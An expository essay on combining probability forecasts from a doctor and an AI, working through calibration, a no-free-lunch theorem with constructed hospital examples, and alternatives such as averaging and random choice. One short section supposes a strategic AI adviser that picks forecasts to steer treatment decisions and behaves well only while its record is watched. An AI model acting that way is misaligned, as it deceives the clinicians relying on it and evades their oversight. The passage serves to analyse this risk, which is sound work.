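# Limits on Combining the Judgments of Agents That Cannot Verify Each Other's Reliability

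## Combining forecasts from agents one cannot check

Forecast combination is the study of how to turn several probability estimates for the same event into one estimate or decision. Statisticians and economists have worked on it for more than half a century, first with human experts and statistical models and now also with AI systems. The problem is hardest when nobody can tell which forecaster to believe in a given case.

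Suppose a doctor puts the probability that a patient has pneumonia at 30%, and an AI adviser puts it at 80%. Someone must decide whether to treat the patient, and partial treatment is not an option. Neither the doctor nor the AI can tell which patients the other tends to judge correctly.

Disagreements of this size are fairly common. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same written cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier survey. For a woman with a positive mammogram, the clinicians' median probability of breast cancer was 50% and the model's was 8%; the medical literature supports 3% to 9%. For a man with a positive urine culture but no symptoms, the clinicians' median probability of an infection was 80% and the model's was 90%; the literature supports 8%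 at most. The model's estimate was within the supported range in the first case, where the two differed widely, and both estimates were far too high in the second, where they were close, so the size of the disagreement did not show whether either estimate was accurate.

### Forecasts, calibration and accuracy

Here, a forecast is the probability an agent gives that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. An agent is calibrated if, in the long run, a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out yes. For example, if the AI is calibrated, eight in ten of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia will have it over the long run, as will three in ten of the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 30% chance.

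An agent turns a forecast into a decision by rounding it to yes if it is above 50% and to no if it is below. Accuracy is the share of these decisions that are right. The AI decides yes for all ten patients it gave a forecast of 80%, and is right eight times. The doctor gave ten patients a forecast of 30%, so decides no for all of them and is right seven times. In general, a calibrated agent that forecasts p is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and its accuracy is the average of that larger number over all its cases. It can therefore calculate its accuracy from its forecasts alone, before any outcome is known.

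Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, uses the unrounded forecast. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. For the AI's ten patients, the gap is 0.2 eight times and 0.8 twice, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If it rains on a third of days, someone who forecasts 33% every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes this point about any constant forecast of the base rate. *Calibeating* (2022) contrasts two calibrated forecasters, one with a squared error of 0 and the other with 1/4, which is what a person gets by answering 50% every day. Calibration does guarantee that an agent's stated uncertainty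 is accurate on average, which seems to be what one would want to know before combining its forecasts with another agent's.

### Three natural rules

A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the agents' forecasts into one yes-or-no decision. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) mentions three obvious ones: averaging the forecasts and rounding, taking a majority vote, and following the most confident agent (the one whose forecast is furthest from 50%).

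In the pneumonia case the average is 55%, which favours treatment. Following the most confident agent gives the same result, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. A vote is tied. If a second doctor joins and says 45%, the vote goes two to one against treatment, while the average (just under 52%) and the most confident agent still favour it. The choice of rule can therefore change the decision, and there are sound arguments for each.

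The squared error of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the agents' squared errors. If the patient does have pneumonia, the doctor's squared error is 0.49 and the AI's is 0.04, which average 0.265, while the squared error of their average forecast of 55% is about 0.20. Averaging is therefore never worse than the worst agent in squared error, as Peng and colleagues point out. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that the mean of ten AI forecasts did much better than one forecast picked at random, and that the median or a trimmed mean did about as well as the mean. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a decision made by rounding the average forecast, because rounding treats 55% the same as 99%.

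Majority voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. Studies of radiologists offer some support. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, the majority of three, five, seven or nine readers beat the group's average reader in every simulated group, on a measure that combines catching the ill and clearing the healthy. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that groups of radiologists under any of three pooling rules beat even their best member. But working separately does not guarantee the independent errors that Condorcet's theorem requires, because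 readers who all learned from the same textbook may still miss the same fractures.

The case for following the most confident agent rests on calibration. If the AI is right 80% of the time when it says 80%, and the doctor, who leans towards "no" when saying 30%, is right 70% of the time in those cases, then following the AI seems better. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested this rule on 29 pairs of men who each looked for a faint visual target and rated their confidence. When the partners were about equally good at the task, always taking the more confident partner's answer beat the better of the two. When one partner had less than about 0.6 times the other's sensitivity, the rule did worse than the better partner alone. Poor calibration could explain this, since participants marked their confidence on a five-step scale and nobody had checked that a given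 step meant the same thing for both partners. The rule still looks safe for properly calibrated agents.

### What a combination should achieve

These studies compare the combined judgment with that of the average member, a random member or the best member. The most demanding standard is complementarity, where the combination does better than each member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this as the team having a smaller error than both the human and the AI. For example, if a doctor is right on 70% of patients and an AI on 80%, the pair must be right on more than 80%.

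Ferrario and colleagues also list problems with using it as a guide. One can compute it only after the true answers are known, so the doctor cannot use it to decide whom to follow beforehand. It is also relative, so two very poor forecasters can achieve it by being slightly less poor together.

Peng and colleagues ask for much less. They call a collaboration strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate agent in any setting. In the example, the pair would have to reach only 70%. This is still difficult because the strategy has to meet the requirement for every possible joint distribution of calibrated forecasts and outcomes. One easy way to do so is to always follow the same agent, but then the strategy doesn't combine the forecasts.

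### What an agent may not know about its partner

"Unknown reliability" can mean at least three things, and they are easy to run together.

An agent may not know its partner's average accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants who read language models' answers to multiple-choice questions generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise. About half the participants learned how accurate the AI was, and the rest learned nothing about it. Kovach and colleagues note that when someone does not know how a recommendation is produced, probability theory does not single out one correct revision without further assumptions. A participant who revises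 by ten points and another who revises by forty may therefore both be reasoning correctly.

Knowing which forecaster is more accurate on average is not enough to decide how to combine their forecasts, because the less accurate one can still add useful information. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. The best language model had a squared error about 25% higher than that of the calibrated existing forecasts. Mixing in the models' forecasts still cut the squared error by 3.35%, because some of the models' disagreements with the existing forecasts were in the direction of the correct answer. However, the paper set the mixing weights using earlier questions with known answers, which the doctor and the AI lack.

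An agent may also not know whether its partner is calibrated, and many agents are not. In the survey of 553 clinicians mentioned above, the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia in a typical case, before any X-ray, was 80%, compared with 25% to 42% in the literature (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*). Language models have shown a milder form of the same fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, none newer than 2025, and found that their confidence averaged 88% while 79% of their answers were right. Subtracting nine points from every confidence estimate would not fix this, because the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

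Even perfect calibration and a known average accuracy don't help determine whether the doctor or the AI is right when they disagree. A constructed example shows why. Two hospitals each see eighteen patients. In both, the doctor gives ten patients a probability of 30%, the AI gives ten patients a probability of 80%, and two patients are in both groups. For each of the remaining sixteen patients, either the doctor or the AI is unsure, and the other is certain and correct.

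| Patients | Doctor's forecast | AI's forecast | Ill in hospital A | Ill in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 30% | 0% or 100%, always correct | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0% or 100%, always correct | 80% | 6 | 8 |

In each hospital, three of the ten patients to whom the doctor gives a 30% chance of being ill are ill, as are eight of the ten to whom the AI gives an 80% chance. Both agents are calibrated in both hospitals. Each agent's accuracy is also the same in both, with the doctor right on 15 of 18 patients and the AI right on 16. Yet when the doctor says 30% and the AI says 80%, the patient is always ill in hospital A and never ill in hospital B. The hospitals differ in the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of forecasts and outcome occurs, and neither agent can determine it from its own record.

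An agent's calibration holds across all the cases where it gives a certain forecast, but it may not hold within the subset where its partner has given a particular forecast. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved a related result for a person who receives an AI's confidence. Even if the AI is perfectly calibrated overall, a higher number from it may go with a *lower* chance of yes among the cases where the person has a given level of confidence. A person who sensibly trusts higher numbers more will then make worse decisions than the same information allows.

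People usually fill this gap with an assumption. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The radiologists' revisions fitted a model in which they gave the AI too little weight and treated its forecast as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. In the opening case, if half of such patients have pneumonia, assuming independence would mean multiplying the odds. Multiplying 3/7 by 4 gives about 1.7, or a probability of 63%, which is wrong in both hospital A and hospital B.

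The theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that the agents are calibrated but that their joint distribution is unknown. A rule that treats the disputed patients gets all 18 right in hospital A and 16 in hospital B, which still equals the AI's score, so this example does not show that any of the natural rules fails. A proof is needed to show that such losses can add up until a rule does worse than both agents.

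### Honest and strategic partners

All of this assumes a partner that reports what it believes, even if its quality is unknown and its errors fall where they cause problems. A strategic partner instead chooses its forecasts to bring about a particular decision.

Deliberately wrong advice can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with an AI suggestion that the experimenters had falsified. Very experienced readers' rate of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because the experimenters fixed the errors in advance, these figures show the effect of bad advice more than the effect of an adviser who watches the radiologists and chooses when to mislead them.

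Calibration would not reliably expose a strategic adviser either. Hospital B could be an accident, in which the AI's two mistakes happen to fall on patients the doctor was inclined to judge correctly. Equally, the AI could have known every diagnosis, wanted those two healthy patients treated, and hidden them by giving them the same 80% forecast as eight ill patients. The forecasts, outcomes and calibration are identical in both cases. An honest partner's pattern of errors may well persist, so one can learn it from past cases, but a strategic partner can behave well while someone is tracking its record and change when a decision it cares about comes along.

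## A proof that no fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts is safe

In hospital B above, the rule treated the two disputed patients and still performed as well as the AI. With more disputed patients, the same kind of error can make a rule perform worse than both agents, even when both are honest and calibrated.

### An example with 76 patients

Suppose the same doctor and the same AI each assess 38 patients in an east ward and 38 in a west ward. The west ward is a copy of the east ward with the agents' roles exchanged.

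| Ward | Patients | Doctor's forecast | AI's forecast | Have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 7 | 30% | 80% | none |
| East | 28 | 100% | 80% | all |
| East | 3 | 30% | 100% | all |
| West | 7 | 80% | 30% | none |
| West | 28 | 80% | 100% | all |
| West | 3 | 100% | 30% | all |

Both agents are calibrated. Across the two wards, the doctor forecasts 30% for ten patients, three of whom are ill, and 80% for 35 patients, 28 of whom are ill. The doctor forecasts 100% for the remaining 31, all of whom are ill. The AI has the same record.

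In the east ward, the doctor is right about 35 patients and wrong only about the three ill patients to whom the doctor gave a 30% forecast. The AI leans towards pneumonia for every patient there, so it is right about 31. The scores are reversed in the west ward, so each agent is right about 66 of the 76 patients overall, or 87%.

Suppose the hospital always follows the more confident agent. In each ward there are seven patients for whom one agent says 30% and the other 80%. The agent that says 80% is more confident, so the hospital treats all 14, but all 14 are healthy. It is right about everyone else, because one agent is certain in each of those cases. The hospital therefore makes 62 correct decisions (82%), four fewer than either agent makes alone. Averaging the two forecasts and rounding gives the same 62, since the average is 55% for these 14 patients and at least 65% for the others.

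Each agent alone makes ten mistakes, seven when it forecasts 80% and three when it forecasts 30%. Following the more confident agent avoids the mistakes made at 30% but repeats the mistakes both agents make at 80%.

Anyone who knew the joint distribution could be right about all 76 patients by treating everybody except those with one forecast of 30% and one of 80%. A more cautious rule, which treats only when both agents lean towards pneumonia, does badly in other wards. Suppose that 12 ill patients get 30% from the doctor and 80% from the AI, 28 healthy patients get 30% and 0%, and three healthy patients get 0% and 80%. A second ward with the doctor's and the AI's forecasts swapped brings the total to 86 patients. Both agents are again calibrated, and each is right about 71 patients. The cautious rule leaves all 24 ill patients untreated and is right about only 62.

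### The theorem

Peng and colleagues proved that, for any number of agents n, every rule of this kind that actually combines the forecasts has such a weakness.

A *collaboration setting* consists of a population of cases, each with some probability of turning out yes, and n agents who each give every case a calibrated forecast. The agents may have different information, and their errors may be related in any way.

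A collaboration strategy uses only the n forecasts for a case, not the patient's ward, the X-ray or any past outcomes. It is also deterministic, so the same list of forecasts always leads to the same decision.

In symbols, the accuracy of a calibrated agent i is an average over all cases:

accuracy of agent i = E[max(Pᵢ, 1 − Pᵢ)]

For either agent in the two wards, this gives (35 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.7 + 31 × 1) / 76, which is 66/76. (The paper also prints a formula that averages the gap between decisions and outcomes and calls it accuracy. That is actually the error rate, but the slip does not affect the proof.)

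A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it follows the rounded forecast of the same agent, k, in all but two cases. When agent k's forecast is exactly 50%, the strategy must always give the same answer, either yes or no. When any agent's forecast is exactly 0% or 100%, the strategy may give either answer.

The theorem is that every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative. That is, a strategy that never does worse than the least accurate agent must always follow the same agent, apart from these exceptions.

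Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident agent are therefore all unreliable. So is any other formula or lookup table that uses only the forecasts, however it was chosen, if for each agent it sometimes disagrees with that agent when none of the agents is certain. The theorem does not cover rules that pick an agent at random or combined forecasts scored by squared error.

The converse of the theorem is false, although the paper restates the theorem with "if and only if" before proving it. The definition of non-collaborative allows a strategy to do anything when an agent is certain, so it includes a strategy that follows the doctor when no agent is certain and contradicts any agent that is. If both agents are always certain, and so always right, that strategy is always wrong. The proof shows only that reliable strategies are non-collaborative, which is the direction that matters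 here.

### The proof

The proof takes any strategy that combines forecasts and constructs a setting where that strategy does worse than all the agents. The setting needs calibrated agents, which are easy to construct. An agent is automatically calibrated if it sorts the cases into groups, in any way, and forecasts for every case the share of its group that turns out yes. In the east ward, the doctor cannot tell the seven healthy patients from three of the ill ones, so the doctor gives all ten a 30% chance of being ill. The AI cannot tell the same seven from the other 28 ill patients, so it gives all 35 an 80% chance.

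**A setting where the strategy loses to agent k.** Suppose the strategy departs from agent k for some list of forecasts p₁, …, pₙ, none of them 0 or 1, and that agent k's forecast is not exactly one half. Suppose also that the strategy's answer there is yes, which means that agent k leans towards no. The construction uses one block of disputed cases and one further block for each agent:

- In the disputed block, every case is a no.
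- In agent i's block, every case is a yes, and there are pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) cases for each case in the disputed block.
- Agent i cannot tell its own block from the disputed block, but recognises all the other blocks and is certain about them.

If the disputed block has one case and agent i's block has pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), the two together have 1 / (1 − pᵢ) cases, and the share that are yes is pᵢ. Agent i therefore gives forecast pᵢ throughout both blocks. This holds for every agent, so each disputed case comes with the list p₁, …, pₙ. The strategy returns yes for that list, so it is wrong about every disputed case.

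Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 give blocks of 3/7 and 4 cases for each disputed case. Multiplying by seven gives 7 disputed cases and blocks of 3 and 28, as in the east ward. If the strategy's answer is no, the construction swaps yes and no throughout and uses (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ for the block sizes. This version produces the 12, 28 and 3 patients in the example where the cautious rule failed.

**The strategy loses to agent k and beats no agent.** The strategy is wrong about the disputed block and at best right about everything else. Each agent i is also right about everything outside the disputed block and its own block. We therefore only need to check how agent i does on those two blocks, where it gives the same forecast and so the same answer.

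If agent i leans yes, it is wrong about the disputed block and right about its own, so it matches the best the strategy can do. If it leans no, it is right about the disputed block and wrong about its own. In that case pᵢ is below one half, so pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) is below 1 and the agent's own block is the smaller of the two. The agent therefore makes fewer mistakes than the strategy. If pᵢ is exactly one half, the blocks are the same size, and the agent does at least as well as the strategy either way.

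Agent k leans towards no, so it does strictly better than the strategy, and every other agent does at least as well as the strategy. In the east ward, agent k is the doctor, who makes three mistakes, while the AI and the strategy make seven each.

**Combining the settings.** In a single such setting, the strategy may still tie with some of the agents, as it ties with the AI in the east ward, so the proof needs a setting for each agent. A strategy that doesn't always follow the same agent must depart from each agent somewhere, and each departure gives a setting where the strategy loses to that agent and beats none of the others. In an equal mixture of these n settings, the strategy's accuracy is its average over the settings, as is each agent's. Every agent beats the strategy in one setting and does at least as well in the rest, so the strategy is strictly worse than all of them in the mixture.

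Mixing the parts preserves calibration, because if 80% of the cases with a forecast of 80% are yes in each part, then 80% of them are yes in the whole. The strategy can't tell which part a case comes from, since it receives only the forecasts. A hospital that knew to follow the doctor in the east ward and the AI in the west ward would get 70 of the 76 patients right, but the forecasts don't show where each agent does well.

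The same construction can make majority voting less accurate than every individual agent. For the earlier forecasts of 30%, 80% and 45%, where the majority is against treatment, it puts 36 ill patients in the disputed block and 84, 9 and 44 healthy patients in the agents' own blocks. Three such wards, with each agent taking each role once, contain 519 patients. Each agent judges 438 of them correctly, while the majority judges 411 correctly. This doesn't contradict Condorcet's theorem, which requires independent errors, because the two agents who lean towards no in each ward miss the same 36 ill patients.

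A rule can also be unreliable even if it rarely departs from an agent's judgment. Suppose the hospital follows the doctor in the original two wards, except when the AI is certain. It gets 69 of the 76 patients right. If it adds one more exception, to treat whenever the doctor says 30% and the AI says 80%, it gets 62 right and does worse than both agents.

The argument so far shows that a reliable strategy must follow some agent k whenever that agent's forecast is not 50% and no agent is certain. Letting the other agents break the tie when agent k is at exactly 50% is also unsafe, even though agent k's own guess is then right only half the time.

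An example with forty patients shows why no fixed rule is safe. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, and the hospital follows the doctor unless the doctor says exactly 50%, in which case it follows the AI. Among ten of the patients, the doctor is certain and correct about eight and gives 50% to the other two, one healthy and one ill. The AI gives 80% to that healthy patient and to four ill patients, and 20% to that ill patient and to four healthy patients. The AI is calibrated on these ten, but it is wrong about both patients the doctor is undecided about. The hospital is therefore right about eight, while a doctor who always guesses "ill" at 50% is right about nine.

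So far the hospital has only matched the AI, which is also correct for eight patients. The AI judges the remaining 30 patients well, but the doctor cannot tell them apart. The AI gives ten of them a forecast of 10% and twenty a forecast of 90%, and is correct for 27. The doctor gives all 30 a forecast of about 63% and is correct for 19. The hospital follows the doctor here, so it is also correct for 19. Over all 40 patients, the AI is correct for 35, the doctor for 28 and the hospital for 27.

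The general proof works the same way. It takes two lists of forecasts where agent k is at 50% and the strategy gives opposite answers. It then builds a setting where both answers are wrong and mixes in enough cases where agent k is by far the weakest agent. A strategy that always gives the same answer when agent k is at 50% avoids this, because it is right exactly as often as agent k.

### Why calibration is not enough

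All these examples rely on forecasts that, as in hospitals A and B, are calibrated overall but not once the partner's forecast is known. In the east ward, the AI gives 35 patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, and 28 of them, or 80%, have it. But the doctor's forecast splits these patients into 28 who are all ill and seven who are all healthy, so 80% is wrong for both groups.

A rule that combines forecasts uses the other agents' forecasts to determine when to follow each agent. It therefore relies on an agent only in selected cases, and an agent that is calibrated overall may not be calibrated in those cases. Peng and colleagues point out that even a forecast of 95% may be far from calibrated when the rule follows it.

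The missing property is called cross-calibration. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, build on earlier work by Feinberg and Stewart and call a forecaster cross-calibrated if its forecasts match observed frequencies within every group of cases where each forecaster's forecast stays the same. They show that this is stronger than calibration. For yes-or-no questions, a forecaster is cross-calibrated exactly when nobody could improve its forecasts by also looking at the others'. Proofs about agents who take turns exchanging forecasts use a related condition called conversation calibration.

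Two cross-calibrated agents can never disagree. Patients with the same pair of forecasts have only one true frequency of illness, and both forecasts would have to equal it. So if a doctor says 30% and a calibrated AI says 80%, at least one of them is miscalibrated for the patients who get that pair of forecasts. We can't tell which one from the disagreement alone, and it may be both, as in the two wards, where the true frequency is zero.

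If the hospital knew that one agent was cross-calibrated, it could follow that agent and ignore the rest, but cross-calibration is much harder to check than ordinary calibration. Strähl and Ziegel simulated two forecasters, one of whom knew the true probability of each event, and sorted the forecasts into five ranges. The forecaster who knew the true probabilities should pass a test of cross-calibration, but passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 events and 85% of the time with a million. There are 25 combinations of ranges to check, and some of them rarely occur.

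### Why certainty is an exception

A forecast of 100% is different because a group's frequency can be 100% only if it is 100% in every subgroup, whereas a frequency of 80% can be the average of 100% in one subgroup and 0% in another. If every patient to whom the AI gives 100% is ill, then those to whom the doctor gives 30% are ill too, and the doctor's forecast changes nothing. The same holds for 0%. Two calibrated agents can't be certain of opposite answers, so following any agent that is certain never produces a conflict.

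This leaves one safe way to collaborate. The hospital can follow one agent by default and let the other overrule it only when the other is certain. The hospital then never does worse than the default agent and can do better than both, which is complementarity. In the two wards, following the doctor except when the AI is certain gets 69 patients right, compared with 66 for each agent alone. Peng and colleagues describe this as giving one party the main responsibility and having the other correct obvious mistakes. They compare it with the automated systems that sometimes make line calls in tennis and offside calls in soccer.

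Being very confident does not qualify. Suppose the AI may overrule the doctor whenever it is at least 99% sure. The construction from the proof gives the following 741 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's forecast | AI's forecast | Have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 99% | none |
| 3 | 30% | 100% | all |
| 693 | 100% | 99% | all |
| 7 | 80% | 30% | none |
| 28 | 80% | 100% | all |
| 3 | 100% | 30% | all |

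Both agents are calibrated, and each makes ten mistakes on the 741 patients, but the hospital makes 14. It follows the AI for the seven patients in the first row, where the AI's 99% forecasts are all wrong, and follows the doctor for the seven in the fourth row, where the doctor is wrong.

However, the loss is only about half a percentage point. The hospital overrules the doctor only when the AI is at least 99% sure, and a calibrated AI is wrong in at most 1% of those cases. The hospital's accuracy can therefore never be more than one percentage point below the doctor's. The rule is still unreliable by the theorem's definition, since any shortfall makes a rule unreliable, but many hospitals would accept such a small risk to catch some of the doctor's mistakes.

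The harder problem is that both the exact exception and this approximate version require the AI to be calibrated at the extremes. Letting a calibrated AI overrule the doctor when it assigns a probability of 100% loses no accuracy, but if the AI is wrong in one in twenty of those cases, the loss can be as large as five percentage points. Many of the clinicians and language models in the surveys above were overconfident, so when either expresses certainty, that is weak evidence that the exception applies.

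The theorem doesn't require any agent to be certain, although most of these examples include an agent who is. Suppose each 100% forecast in the original two wards becomes 99%, and one in a hundred of the patients given that forecast is healthy. If the numbers of patients are adjusted to keep both agents calibrated, following whichever agent is more confident is still about five percentage points less accurate than following either agent alone.

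### Comparison with two older theorems

Peng and colleagues call their theorem a "no free lunch" result, after Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). That paper studied algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. It proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions, so an algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others. Both results imply that a method needs some knowledge about the problem to have a general guarantee.

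Wolpert and Macready's older theorem is about averages, and they note that it does not directly address worst cases. The theorem of Peng and colleagues is only about worst cases. It shows that each combining rule it covers fails in at least one setting, but not how common such settings are or how well the rule does on average. A rule that improved decisions in almost every real hospital could still be unreliable. The theorems also differ in scope. Wolpert and Macready's applies equally to all algorithms, including those that make random choices, while the newer theorem covers only deterministic rules, excluding some that are safe.

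The other comparison is with Arrow's theorem on voting, and the conclusions look very similar. Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) examines ways to turn the rankings of a society's members into one collective ranking. It proves that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, every method that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions is either "imposed or dictatorial". An imposed method fixes some choices in advance whatever people want, and a dictatorial one always agrees with the strict preferences of one person. Agent k resembles Arrow's dictator but in one respect has even more control. Other people's preferences can still matter where the dictator is indifferent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, but when agent k is undecided at 50%, a reliable strategy cannot let the other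 agents settle the matter unless one of them is certain.

Unlike the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which applies to a choice between two answers, Arrow's theorem requires at least three options. It depends on collective preferences that run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. With only two options no circle is possible, and majority voting meets all his conditions. More importantly, Arrow was combining preferences, and he rejected the idea of a social good that exists independently of what people want. He called his conditions value judgments, which one could dispute, and much of the later debate has been about which of them to give up. A society could not learn from any amount of data which of its members has the correct preferences. But whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on anyone's preferences, so a hospital that records the outcomes can learn which agent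 tends to be right when they disagree.

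## What the theorem assumes, and what changes when an assumption is dropped

The theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that a deterministic rule makes yes-or-no decisions from the forecasts of perfectly calibrated agents, that the score is accuracy, and that every setting is possible. If the score is squared error instead, or if the rule may be randomized, a combination can be guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate agent, but not to match the best one. These guarantees weaken if the agents may be imperfectly calibrated.

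### Squared error instead of accuracy

Suppose the doctor forecasts p, the AI forecasts q, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. Write a = p − y and b = q − y for the gaps between each forecast and the outcome. The gap for the average forecast is (a + b)/2, and its square is

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4

Since a − b equals p − q, the outcome drops out of the last term. Averaging over all cases gives

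squared error of the average forecast = agents' mean squared error − ¼ × mean squared gap between their forecasts

The average forecast therefore does better than the worse agent if the two forecasts ever differ. The derivation uses only algebra, so it holds for miscalibrated agents and for any pattern of shared errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the same identity for any number of AI forecasters and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). It adds that a later paper extended the result to other scores, including the logarithmic score.

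In the two wards with 76 patients, where following the more confident agent did worse than following either agent, the numbers are as follows.

| Patients | The two forecasts | Have pneumonia | Agents' mean squared error | Average forecast | Its squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30% and 80% | none | 0.365 | 55% | 0.3025 |
| 56 | 80% and 100% | all | 0.02 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 30% and 100% | all | 0.245 | 65% | 0.1225 |

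Each agent has a squared error of about 0.101 over the 76 patients. Averaging their forecasts lowers this error by a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. That gap is about 0.114, so the error falls by about 0.029, to about 0.073, which is more than a quarter below either agent's. But when the hospital rounds the average forecast to a decision, the decision is correct for only 62 patients, compared with 66 for each agent.

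The two scores conflict because of the 14 patients in the first row. Lowering their average forecast from 55% to 49% would reduce its squared error only from 0.30 to 0.24, but would correct all 14 decisions. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) describes the same contrast in machine learning, where a combination of classifiers can make more mistakes than its members do on average.

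Rounding the average forecast would be safe if the average were calibrated, but averages of calibrated forecasts generally aren't. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) cites a proof of this by Ranjan and Gneiting. In the table, no patient with an average forecast of 55% is ill, and every patient with an average of 65% or 90% is.

Averaging can also produce a larger squared error than using the better agent's forecast alone. Suppose the AI gives each of 70 patients an 80% chance of being ill. The doctor has the same information plus the result of one more test, and gives 20 of the patients a 30% chance and the other 50 a 100% chance. If both are calibrated, the squared error is 0.06 for the doctor, 0.085 for the average of the two forecasts and 0.16 for the AI.

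No other fixed rule is guaranteed to match the better agent either. If the doctor forecasts 30% and the AI forecasts 80%, the rule would have to return 30% when the doctor knows everything the AI knows, because the doctor's forecast is then the best one available. It would have to return 80% for the same two forecasts when the AI knows everything the doctor knows.

### Choosing an agent at random

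Suppose the hospital tosses a fair coin for each patient and follows the doctor on heads and the AI on tails. Its expected accuracy is the mean of the two agents' accuracies, so if the doctor is right for 70% of patients and the AI for 80%, the hospital's is 75%. Because the mean always lies between the lower and higher accuracies, or equals both when they are the same, the coin toss meets the standard of reliability in expectation but cannot produce complementarity.

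In the two wards, the agents agree about 56 patients and are right about all of them. They disagree about the other 20. The question is yes-or-no, so exactly one agent is right whenever they disagree, and the coin flip gives the right answer for about ten of the 20. The expected total is 66 correct answers, four more than from following the more confident agent.

The guarantee covers only the expected number of patients the hospital gets right. If the hospital tosses a coin separately for each patient, there is a 41% chance that it gets fewer than 66 right. It can avoid this by tossing once and following the chosen agent for every patient, which gives exactly that agent's accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the coin only chooses between two non-collaborative strategies. The hospital can also keep the exception for certainty and toss only when neither agent is certain,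 which raises the expected total to 69.

Several papers have found that following an agent chosen at random is hard to improve on. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who each recommend yes or no and are all equally good. The decision-maker knows how often an agent errs in each direction but not how the agents' errors are related. In this setting, no rule can guarantee more accuracy than following a random agent. The proof starts from the case where all the agents always give the same answer, so no rule can do better than a single agent. Choosing at random does as well as a single agent however the errors are related, so its guarantee can't be beaten.

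They also measured regret, which here means the shortfall in accuracy against someone who knows how the errors are related. With enough agents, choosing at random has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule. For example, ten agents are enough if each is wrong on 10% of the yes cases and 10% of the no cases. With only two agents, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is more complicated and depends on the error rates.

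Majority voting does very badly by the same measure. In one case of the construction, 100 agents are each right 51% of the time. On 49 of every 51 questions, 49 agents are right and 51 are wrong, and on the other two all 100 are right. The majority is therefore right on two questions in 51, or about 4%, while a randomly chosen agent is right 51% of the time. Someone who knew the pattern could be right every time by siding with the minority whenever there was one.

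The coin toss is still useful when errors are independent. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) covers two experts whose information is independent once the truth is fixed. Following them when they agree and tossing a coin when they disagree has a worst-case regret of 0.25 relative to someone who knows the information structure. No other randomized rule has a lower worst-case regret, even if each expert also predicts the other's recommendation.

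*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses random choice as a benchmark for forecasts. If each additional expert adds less than the one before, picking one of k experts at random and reporting their forecast achieves at least 1/k of the improvement that all the experts' information together would bring. No rule can guarantee more under that condition alone, but some can under stronger conditions.

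### Known accuracies and known frequencies

A hospital that knows each agent's average accuracy, for example from calibrated agents' own forecasts, can be sure of matching the more accurate agent by following it. But the hospital still doesn't know when to switch to the other agent. In the two wards, each agent is right for 66 patients, so average accuracy gives the hospital no reason to prefer either one.

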